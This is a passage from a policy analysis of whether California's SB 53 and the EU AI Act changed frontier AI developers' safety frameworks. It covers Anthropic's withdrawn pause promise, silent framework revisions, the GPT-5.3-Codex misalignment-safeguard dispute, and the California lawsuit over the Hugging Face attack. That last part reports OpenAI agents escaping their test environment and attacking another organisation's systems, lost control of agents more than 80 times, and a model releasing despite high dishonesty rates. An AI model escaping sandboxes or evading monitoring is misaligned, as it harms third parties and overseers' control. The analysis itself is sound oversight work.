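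Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation for the withdrawal than it first appears. SB 53's framework duties did not cover the pause promise, but its ban on misleading statements did. If Anthropic's leaders shared Karnofsky's belief that no leading developer would really pause, continuing to advertise the promise could have exposed the company to a claim of deception. Legal advice about this risk, or drafts that dropped the promise only after SB 53 passed in September 2025, would support this explanation. Anthropic has not mentioned liability, but that is weak evidence against the explanation because companies seldom publicize such worries.

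The rest of version 3.0 is better evidence against it. Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports and to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Every report adds statements that a state attorney general could examine. A company whose main fear was a lawsuit over misleading claims would more likely have promised to publish less.

Anthropic would most likely have withdrawn the pause commitment even without California's SB 53. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the state enacted the law and almost a year before its duties applied. He says that the poor prospects for stronger regulation were already known by 2026 and did not prompt the revision. Anthropic's policy had contained a narrow exception for competitors' conduct from the start, and the company broadened it in October 2024. Before the legal duties applied, one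 commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* also wrote that they did not expect Anthropic to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards.

This evidence is limited because the AI Act was in force and legislators had introduced SB 53 by February 2025, so Karnofsky formed his view when regulation was already a prospect. It also shows only what one adviser wanted, and the law could have affected when the board agreed or what it agreed to. Dated drafts and board minutes would help settle this, as would the conduct of a developer outside the reach of these laws. If that developer had made a similar promise and dropped it for the same reasons, the law would seem even less important.

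### The force of a promise never put to the test

Anthropic never had to decide whether to halt a training run for lack of safeguards, so nobody can observe what it would have done. The promise may still have affected its conduct, just as a penalty can deter people without being imposed. Anthropic did the ASL-3 work under a policy that called for a pause if the company failed. Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, but he concedes that a possible halt to training is a stronger incentive than embarrassment. The pressure he describes on risk assessments is further evidence that staff did not regard the promise as empty. If everyone had expected Anthropic to ignore it without consequences, nobody would have worried about declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

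The promise was also hard to remove. Karnofsky needed about a year to get the policy changed, and describes the process as long and effortful. A document with no internal standing would have been easier to change, but Anthropic still withdrew the promise before any model had tested it.

Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the company most when compliance was demanding but feasible. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard for misuse at what it called reasonable cost, narrowed the security standard where a stricter one looked unachievable, and dropped the pause commitment when it expected that it could not build the next safeguards alone. Its success in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that it would have paused in 2026, or in 2024 if a model had crossed a threshold sooner than expected.

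## Framework texts of twelve developers before and after the laws took effect

To learn whether the laws changed safety frameworks in general, researchers need to compare the texts of many developers rather than look at Anthropic's decisions alone. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected 43 framework texts for *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study. The texts come from all twelve developers that have published a framework, and they include files that a developer replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments from the old text to the new across twelve of their revisions.

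Zhu mainly wanted to know how much developers tell readers about their revisions, but also split the revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The split isn't a usable test of the law because the revisions before and after that date differ in too many other ways.

### How the study counted changes

*Silent Revision* defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu recorded whether each revision kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added a commitment, or moved it to another document. He counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Dropping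 an item from a list was material if the list began with "including", but not if the items were only examples.

Zhu then checked whether developers had disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Meta wrote in its 2026 changelog that its response to a "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that change was announced. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but not that one definition had lost its numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Zhu counted this change as partially announced. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's 2025 changelog mentioned that a commitment to enable outside research and government access had become discretionary, so that change was classed as silent.

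Eight of the twelve revisions came with the developer's account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of silent changes was 64% (252 of 392) under the strict definition, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and 30% (118 of 392) under the lenient definition, which counts only unmentioned ones.

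Developers also loosened existing commitments much more often than they tightened them. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated one. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and including those lowers the share to just under half. Every change counts equally in these figures, whether a developer dropped a promise to pause or a detail about monitoring.

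Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient definition, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may simply describe the changes they worked on and care about.

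### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows one by one. The codes from three repeat runs of the same model closely matched one another on which changes were material, but often differed from Zhu's on whether an announcement was partial. Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements. After this review, the strict figure had fallen from 67% to 64% and the lenient figure from 53% to 30%.

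Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether developers had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, which Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial. It made little difference to the strict rate in the sample, which was 58% under Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% under the models'.

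Zhu was the only person who coded the texts, and also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. The other coders were all models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The strict figure stayed fairly stable during the study, but the lenient one changed so much that another careful reader could easily arrive at a different number.

### The split at January 1, 2026

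The table gives the strict figures for the eight revisions that came with an account. The share in the last row for each period is calculated from all the changes pooled together.

| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes | Silent | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 24 | 75% |
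| All before SB 53 | | 153 | 92 | 60% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 58 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 54 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| All after SB 53 | | 239 | 160 | 67% |

Silence rose by about 7 percentage points, although one might expect a law meant to increase transparency to reduce it. Zhu notes that there are too few revisions to support a causal claim.

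Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear both before and after the laws took effect. Anthropic rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind fell from 75% to 48%. Pooling their changes gives a rise from 61% to 63%, whereas averaging the two companies' movements gives a fall of about 8 points, because Google DeepMind had the larger movement and fewer changes. The direction therefore depends on how a researcher weights the two companies. Most of the overall rise occurs because OpenAI, at 57%, appears only before the laws took effect, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver, at 71% together, appear only after.

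The format of the announcements may explain the opposite movements better than the law does. Anthropic went from an itemized changelog to a long blog post that explained its reasoning, while Google DeepMind went from a blog post to an itemized changelog. Across the whole sample, silence was lower with itemized accounts (61%) than with narrative ones (70%), although eight revisions are too few to rule out chance. The law could still have influenced the format, because the EU Code requires signatories, including Google, to supply a changelog with each update. But OpenAI published its twelve-item changelog in April 2025, before the Code was final.

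The "after" revisions from Anthropic and Naver may not belong in that group. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy, not the compliance framework that SB 53 governs, and earlier versions of that framework are no longer available to compare. The study doesn't establish that either law covers Naver, a South Korean internet company that is not on the European list of signatories and may not meet California's thresholds. Only a summary of Naver's older text is publicly available, so some commitments in the new version may only appear to be additions. Without these two companies, the "after" figure is still 66%, but Google DeepMind is then the only company with revisions from both before and after the laws took effect, and its silence fell between the two periods.

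The dividing date is also debatable. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 counts as "before", although the EU's duties had begun seven weeks earlier, on August 2, 2025. If that date is the dividing line, silence rises from 56% to 68%, a gap of 12 points instead of 7.

The eight revisions also leave out the most and least open developers. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so their rate of silent changes can't be calculated. Counting all its changes as silent would make the figures 69% before and 72% after, shrinking the gap to 3 points. Anthropic, by contrast, published marked-up comparisons for the four revisions that followed version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the markup showed all five material changes. Including the four revisions would lower the "after" figure, but SB 53 did not start this practice, since Anthropic began publishing such comparisons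 in May 2025.

With only eight revisions, a permutation test can prove little. There are 56 ways to place three of them before the law and five after, all equally likely if the date made no difference. Of these, 11 produce a rise at least as large as the one in the table, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.20. The smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018, and only the two most extreme arrangements would have passed the usual 5% threshold. The test also assumes that any revision could have fallen on either side of the date, although companies choose when to revise.

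Even with a larger sample, this measure would not match what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to explain why it made a material modification, but not to list each commitment it changed, so a developer could fully comply and still have a high silent rate. The Code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but the signatory sends it to the AI Office, and the public may never see it. *Silent Revision* therefore proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction.

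### Meta's additions and xAI's unexplained revision

Meta's 2026 revision contains a third of all the material changes in the "after" group. Of its 81 changes, 57 add commitments, 13 strengthen existing ones and 11 weaken them. On the strict definition, Meta did not fully announce 42 of the 57 new commitments, so most of the changes it did not fully announce added commitments rather than dropping old ones.

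SB 53 could explain some of the additions. Meta's 2025 framework covered two areas of risk, while the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. The California law includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. But Meta was also launching a new model, Muse Spark, which could explain the changes too. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework together with a safety report on Muse Spark and called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous".

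Zhu has released the coding sheet, so researchers could match the 57 additions to SB 53's ten required topics. Additions on required topics that the 2025 version omitted would be the most likely to result from the law. Other additions would more likely come from Meta's own plans or from imitation of other developers.

xAI's documents contain a clearer sign of the law. xAI (2025) revised its framework on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated in the new text that it complied with the act. This is a textbook case of anticipation, and the split at January 1 puts it on the "before" side. The revision made only nine material changes: one weakening, three strengthenings and five additions. So in xAI's own view, its August framework was only a few changes away from meeting California's requirements, which suggests how little the law demanded of the text.

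xAI (2026) made a much larger revision that took effect on June 30. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no changelog, post or statement explaining them. If SB 53 covers xAI, as the December text implies, and the revision was a "material modification", the company had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu's definition of a material change applies to single commitments, whereas the statute's undefined term applies to the whole framework. Still, it would be hard to argue that 44 such changes left the framework materially the same. A search that finds nothing can't prove that nothing exists, but if it is right, xAI had apparently not met one of the law's simplest duties.

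One of those changes may have come from European law. In the December version, xAI said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%. In the June version, it instead promises "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for each risk. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the Code requires signatories to explain how they decide that such a risk is acceptable. xAI thus replaced a threshold that outsiders could check with a standard that it interprets itself. It may also have dropped the number to avoid a promise that California could enforce. In either case, the law would have helped weaken the commitment.

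### Who signed the Code, and how the frameworks scored

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including six of the twelve developers with safety frameworks. xAI announced on July 31, 2025, that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025), so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The other four developers are not on the list, but they did not necessarily refuse to sign, because a company may have no model to which the Safety and Security chapter applies.

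If the Code had made frameworks stronger, signatories' texts should have improved more than those of other developers. The best baseline for this comparison comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the developer "may" do something.

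| Developer | EU Code | Framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | 20% |
| Amazon | Signed | 18% |
| Microsoft | Signed | 18% |
| Cohere | Signed | 8% |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | 16% |
| Meta | Refused | 21% |
| G42 | Not listed | 24% |
| NVIDIA | Not listed | 16% |
| Magic | Not listed | 11% |
| Naver | Not listed | 10% |

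The seven full or partial signatories average 21% and the other five average 16%, but the medians are close, at 18% and 16%. The Code can't have caused much of even this small gap, because most of the texts are older than the Code. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Developers with somewhat stronger frameworks may instead have been more willing to sign, which would bias a later comparison of the two groups in the Code's favor.

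Developers could have promised much more in their voluntary frameworks without inventing anything new. The median score for all twelve was 18%, while a developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is young compared with the industries they drew on. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

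The scores measure the content of the frameworks, which can differ from what developers do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A developer can also do more than it promises. The scores are still a useful baseline because Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed. If someone scored the frameworks again in 2027 and found that scores had generally risen in the areas the laws cover but not in others, that would suggest the laws had improved the texts.

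A framework can weaken just as the law begins to require more, as xAI's did in 2025. Its February draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, published three weeks after xAI said it would sign the safety chapter, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Yet the chapter normally calls for independent evaluators. Someone who read only the framework would conclude that xAI had less of an obligation to use outside testers than before, when it may have had more.

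### Evidence that the Code changed what frameworks cover

Harmful manipulation is a better test of the Code's effect than overall scores, because the Code covers it and SB 53 does not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google added this risk to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code, and treats this as evidence that the Code affected what companies disclose. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the Code, so he has some stake in that conclusion.

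Meta, which did not sign the Code, provides a rough comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI, which did sign, also took up manipulation in 2026, though only tentatively. Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and added loss of control, but manipulation is not one of its three areas of catastrophic risk. One would expect this pattern if the Code had led signatories to cover a subject they would otherwise have left out. The comparison rests on one company that refused to sign, and Meta may have refused partly because it disagreed with the Code about which risks matter. But the timing, the subject and the difference between signatories and Meta all suggest a legal effect on framework texts, and they are better evidence of one than anything in the split at January 1.

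The Index's own comparison of signatories with non-signatories is much weaker evidence. The Index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to acceptable use policies. The eight that signed at least part of the Code averaged 11.2 points more than the five that did not. Without IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, that lead falls to about 4 points. Among the companies that have safety frameworks, the five signatories averaged 35, and Meta, the only non-signatory, scored 31.

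Wan and colleagues believe the Code has had "minimal impact" on transparency so far. Companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the Code was final, and the Act's fines were still a year away. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own reports, compared with two of the five other companies. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those for which the researchers gathered the information, partly because a company can reveal things that outsiders could not find.

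A later edition of the Index could test the law's effect more directly. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they sign the Code, and Wan and colleagues aligned their indicators with the official template for that summary. Training data has been among the least disclosed subjects in every edition. If disclosure improves on training data but not on subjects outside the Act, such as the cost of building a model, the law would be the most likely cause.

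### What later dates could show

New York's framework duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028, which gives researchers more than one date to study. A typical staggered study compares places or companies that a law already covers with those it will cover later. These two laws and California's cover largely the same developers, so researchers have no untreated group and can't use this design.

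Researchers could instead compare passages within each framework. California's law lists ten topics, and New York's law mainly adds that developers must describe them "in detail". If passages on those topics become more specific in 2027 while passages on harmful manipulation do not, New York's law is a plausible cause. A new model or a new head of safety would be more likely to affect both kinds of passage. Researchers would also have to check the versions from late 2026, since developers already know about the requirement and might revise their frameworks early.

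Comparing each developer's framework before and after the law took effect would make better use of a small sample. Suppose that without the law, each framework would be equally likely to become more or less specific. Two frameworks would then both change in the predicted direction a quarter of the time by chance, while those of all seven developers that have revised their frameworks so far would do so only once in 128 times. Each developer would have to publish a version both before and after the law took effect, and even if every framework changed in the predicted direction, some other influence on the whole industry could be the cause.

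The Illinois audits could affect the framework texts even before the audits begin, because a developer that expects an auditor to check every promise has a reason to remove those that are specific or hard to prove. If developers cut such promises from their legal frameworks late in 2027 but keep them in separate voluntary policies, that would be good evidence that they cut them because they feared the audit, not because they had lost interest in safety. Anthropic and OpenAI would be the developers to check, since they already keep both documents.

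Federal preemption would allow the opposite test, because it could remove the state requirements while the frameworks remained. The most useful practices to watch would be those that California requires and Europe does not, such as publishing the whole framework and a justification for each material modification. If developers continued these practices after preemption, neither California's rules nor Europe's would be the reason. Most would probably continue to publish something, since all twelve published frameworks before California required them to. It is much less certain that they would keep explaining their revisions, since they have left many unexplained.

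But Congress is unlikely to provide such a clean reversal. The main proposals would replace the state duties with federal ones, and developers are helping to shape them. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. If the new law required only what OpenAI already does, the company's conduct would stay the same, and researchers could learn nothing from it about the company's motives. The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for only three years, so a developer that expected the state duties to return might keep its procedures in the meantime.

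## The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. Within five days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's SB 53 by failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It was the first public claim of this kind. The dispute is about one row of a table that OpenAI wrote in April 2025, more than eight months before California could enforce it.

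### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of risk. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting practical software vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's tests for High cybersecurity capability. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 8. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not rule out High capability and would therefore treat the model as High.

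The safeguards the table lists for that classification include tighter security, protection against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". The misalignment safeguards protect OpenAI from its own model while staff are using it, so the alleged breach concerns internal use more than the public release.

A neighboring column describes the risk that a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other danger. That passage begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

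OpenAI did not say that it had met the misalignment standard. It monitored internal use of Codex, but not in real time, and acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient. OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

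| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are required | High cyber capability and large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| Support in the text | The list of safeguards has no autonomy condition | The description of the risk has one |
| What would show a breach | Large-scale internal use of the model without adequate safeguards | The same, plus proof that the model had long-range autonomy |
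| Main public evidence | OpenAI's admission about its monitoring | Indirect tests of autonomy and internal expert judgment |

### Which reading fits better

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI wrote the limits on particular safeguards into its list, as with misuse protections "for external deployment", and none of those limits concerns autonomy. The framework also includes a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that claim in a Safeguards Report, rather than treating the lack of capability as a reason not to produce one.

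The framework's purpose gives OpenAI's reading some support. Staff are supposed to identify the plausible ways a risk could arise and choose safeguards for each. If a model can't act alone for long, it may have no plausible way to defeat the company's oversight. The table also calls its lists "guidelines", and the framework leaves OpenAI's leadership to decide whether safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

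Outside critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that OpenAI might be in breach even on its own reading. The company had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it had treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a robust test that could rule out such autonomy.

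The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage cyber scenarios. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Zvi's objection is a strong criticism of OpenAI's judgment but is weaker as proof of a breach, because the framework treats autonomy as a research category with less settled rules and doesn't require OpenAI to assume a model has it when the tests are inconclusive.

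The critics returned to the clause after the July attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. Those were later models, however, so the attack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

### What the state and OpenAI did next

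The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack. As a result, no court has decided which reading is right.

It is also undecided whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law. It did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework, which it now designates as its SB 53 framework, until late May. Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February, but by July she called the document voluntary.

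In the system card, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On August 18, it still described a revision as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent of the disputed clause. Its second tier of cyber risk closely follows the old definition of High, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations and applies the document to internal use "in some cases". If OpenAI did the same thing today, accusing it of breaking its SB 53 framework would be much harder.

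### Three explanations for the same conduct

OpenAI may have followed its policy as it had always understood it. It may have adopted a narrow reading because a broader one would have exposed it to penalties under SB 53. Or it may have disregarded an inconvenient requirement and found a justification afterward. All three explanations are consistent with OpenAI releasing the model when it did, with the safeguards it had.

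OpenAI did act on the requirement in the same row to protect against misuse. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, made some heavy users of risky cyber functions verify their identities, and had outside testers spend 3,526 hours attacking part of the system. So it did not ignore the whole framework. If SB 53 made one requirement in the row enforceable, it made them all enforceable, so the law does not explain why OpenAI treated them differently.

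The readiness of OpenAI's controls is a better explanation. OpenAI modeled its cyber monitoring on controls it had already built for biological risks, but its monitoring of internal use could not stop a misaligned model in time. Feasibility had mattered in the same way at Anthropic.

The law's most likely effect was the note about ambiguity in the system card. OpenAI published the note on the day of the release, so it was not a reply to the Midas Project. Someone at OpenAI had apparently compared the framework with the company's practice and noticed the gap. SB 53 had given the company a new reason to make that comparison, though a careful safety team might have made it anyway. The law probably didn't change the release itself. The possible fines were small, and Zvi wrote that he would not have delayed the model by even a day to avoid them.

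The words "recently realized" have more than one possible explanation. Staff may not originally have understood the clause to depend on autonomy, since that understanding would have given them good reason to develop a robust test for it, and OpenAI still lacked one ten months after publishing the framework. Or the people who wrote the clause may have known what they meant and only later noticed how others would read it. Drafts from April 2025 and the Safety Advisory Group's records from before the release could show which happened.

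OpenAI's conduct before 2026 is only a partial comparison, because no earlier model had triggered the clause. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High either. The company had treated models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but the biology row requires only security and protection against misuse.

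A better test comes from the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, which lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for any model that is High in any category. It is unclear whether this covers every High model or only those that also have long-range autonomy. If OpenAI wrote such reports for its High biology models in 2025 without first checking whether they had long-range autonomy, then its narrow reading was new in 2026, and fear of liability would be a more plausible motive. If it wrote none, then either the narrow reading or the neglect of these reports began before the law.

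### Whether enforcement weakens promises

In Zvi's view, SB 53 makes it possible to hold OpenAI to its framework, but it also punishes the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A competitor that had promised nothing about misalignment could have released the same model without being accused of anything. The clause's unclear wording also gave OpenAI a defense, so a lawyer reviewing the next framework has little reason to make such clauses clearer.

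The compliance documents provide some support for this argument. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, which is less specific than the Preparedness Framework on the point in dispute. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. Both companies kept their voluntary documents, so this is evidence that developers put their more demanding promises where the law has less force, but not that they have stopped making them.

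The vague wording predates the law. A commentary on the April 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called its High standard "super vague" because it asked for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk without saying how much was enough. In the same revision, OpenAI greatly expanded its treatment of misalignment, which had been one sentence in the previous version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements". So OpenAI could write a promise that was both more ambitious and hard to check even before any state could penalize it for a breach.

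Without enforcement, precise promises did not necessarily work better than vague ones. In August 2025, xAI adopted a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The precise limit made the discrepancy easy to see but did not prevent the release. If the law leads companies to replace promises like this with vaguer ones, less may be lost than it seems, because some of the precise promises were not constraining anybody.

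The broadest evidence comes from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. This is what one would expect if the law encouraged companies to cover more subjects while discouraging promises that outsiders could check, but also if companies had never wanted to make such promises.

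In August 2026, OpenAI also called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had lobbied against the original bill. The request came a month after the Hugging Face attack, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that it might create an obstacle for competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a statutory duty would also bind its competitors, which a commitment it sets for itself does not. A developer could therefore weaken its own enforceable promises and still sincerely support a law that imposed the same requirements on every developer.

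### Whether enforcement encourages outsiders to check

The main reply is that enforceable promises give outsiders a reason to compare what a company wrote with what it did. Calvin, Zvi and the Midas Project made this comparison within days or weeks of the release, and OpenAI had to publicly defend its judgment about autonomy. Zvi thought the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to communicate than a complaint about a voluntary policy.

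But outsiders also check companies' promises without relying on SB 53. The Midas Project tracks several companies' policies, and in February 2026 it asked Google about an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first replied that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. The law probably drew more attention to the accusation against OpenAI, but groups like the Midas Project would have examined the release anyway.

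These checks also depend on what companies disclose. The strongest evidence against OpenAI was its own admission that its monitoring was inadequate, which it could have left out when describing the monitoring. SB 53 does not require developers to list every clause they may have failed to meet. If disclosing problems mainly leads to accusations, companies may reveal less in their system cards, leaving outsiders with less to check.

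The next version of the Preparedness Framework will offer some evidence. If OpenAI adds the autonomy condition with a measurable threshold for autonomy, the promise will be narrower but easier to enforce. Without a threshold, OpenAI will keep the discretion that protected it in February. Either way, the change will be hard to attribute to SB 53, because OpenAI is also rewriting the framework in response to the Hugging Face attack and the growing abilities of its models.

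## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack: a state lawsuit and a withheld model

Laws other than SB 53 and the AI Act also give developers reasons to keep their safety promises. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face reported it.

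Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts most kinds of incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, and the known damage here was to computer systems and data. Before signing SB 53, Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, considers the veto a mistake. California still sued OpenAI four months after the attack, using two laws that are not specific to AI.

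### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

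The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provision of its Civil Code, but not SB 53. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" without naming the Preparedness Framework or any other policy. The complaint could still include a claim based on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The state can also use the company's policies without SB 53, by arguing that OpenAI misled people about whether it followed them.

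OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. He was mostly defending what OpenAI did after July, but the state's deception claim depends on whether the company's statements before the attack were true.

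The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and for court orders to end the practices. Such orders could affect OpenAI's testing more than a fine would.

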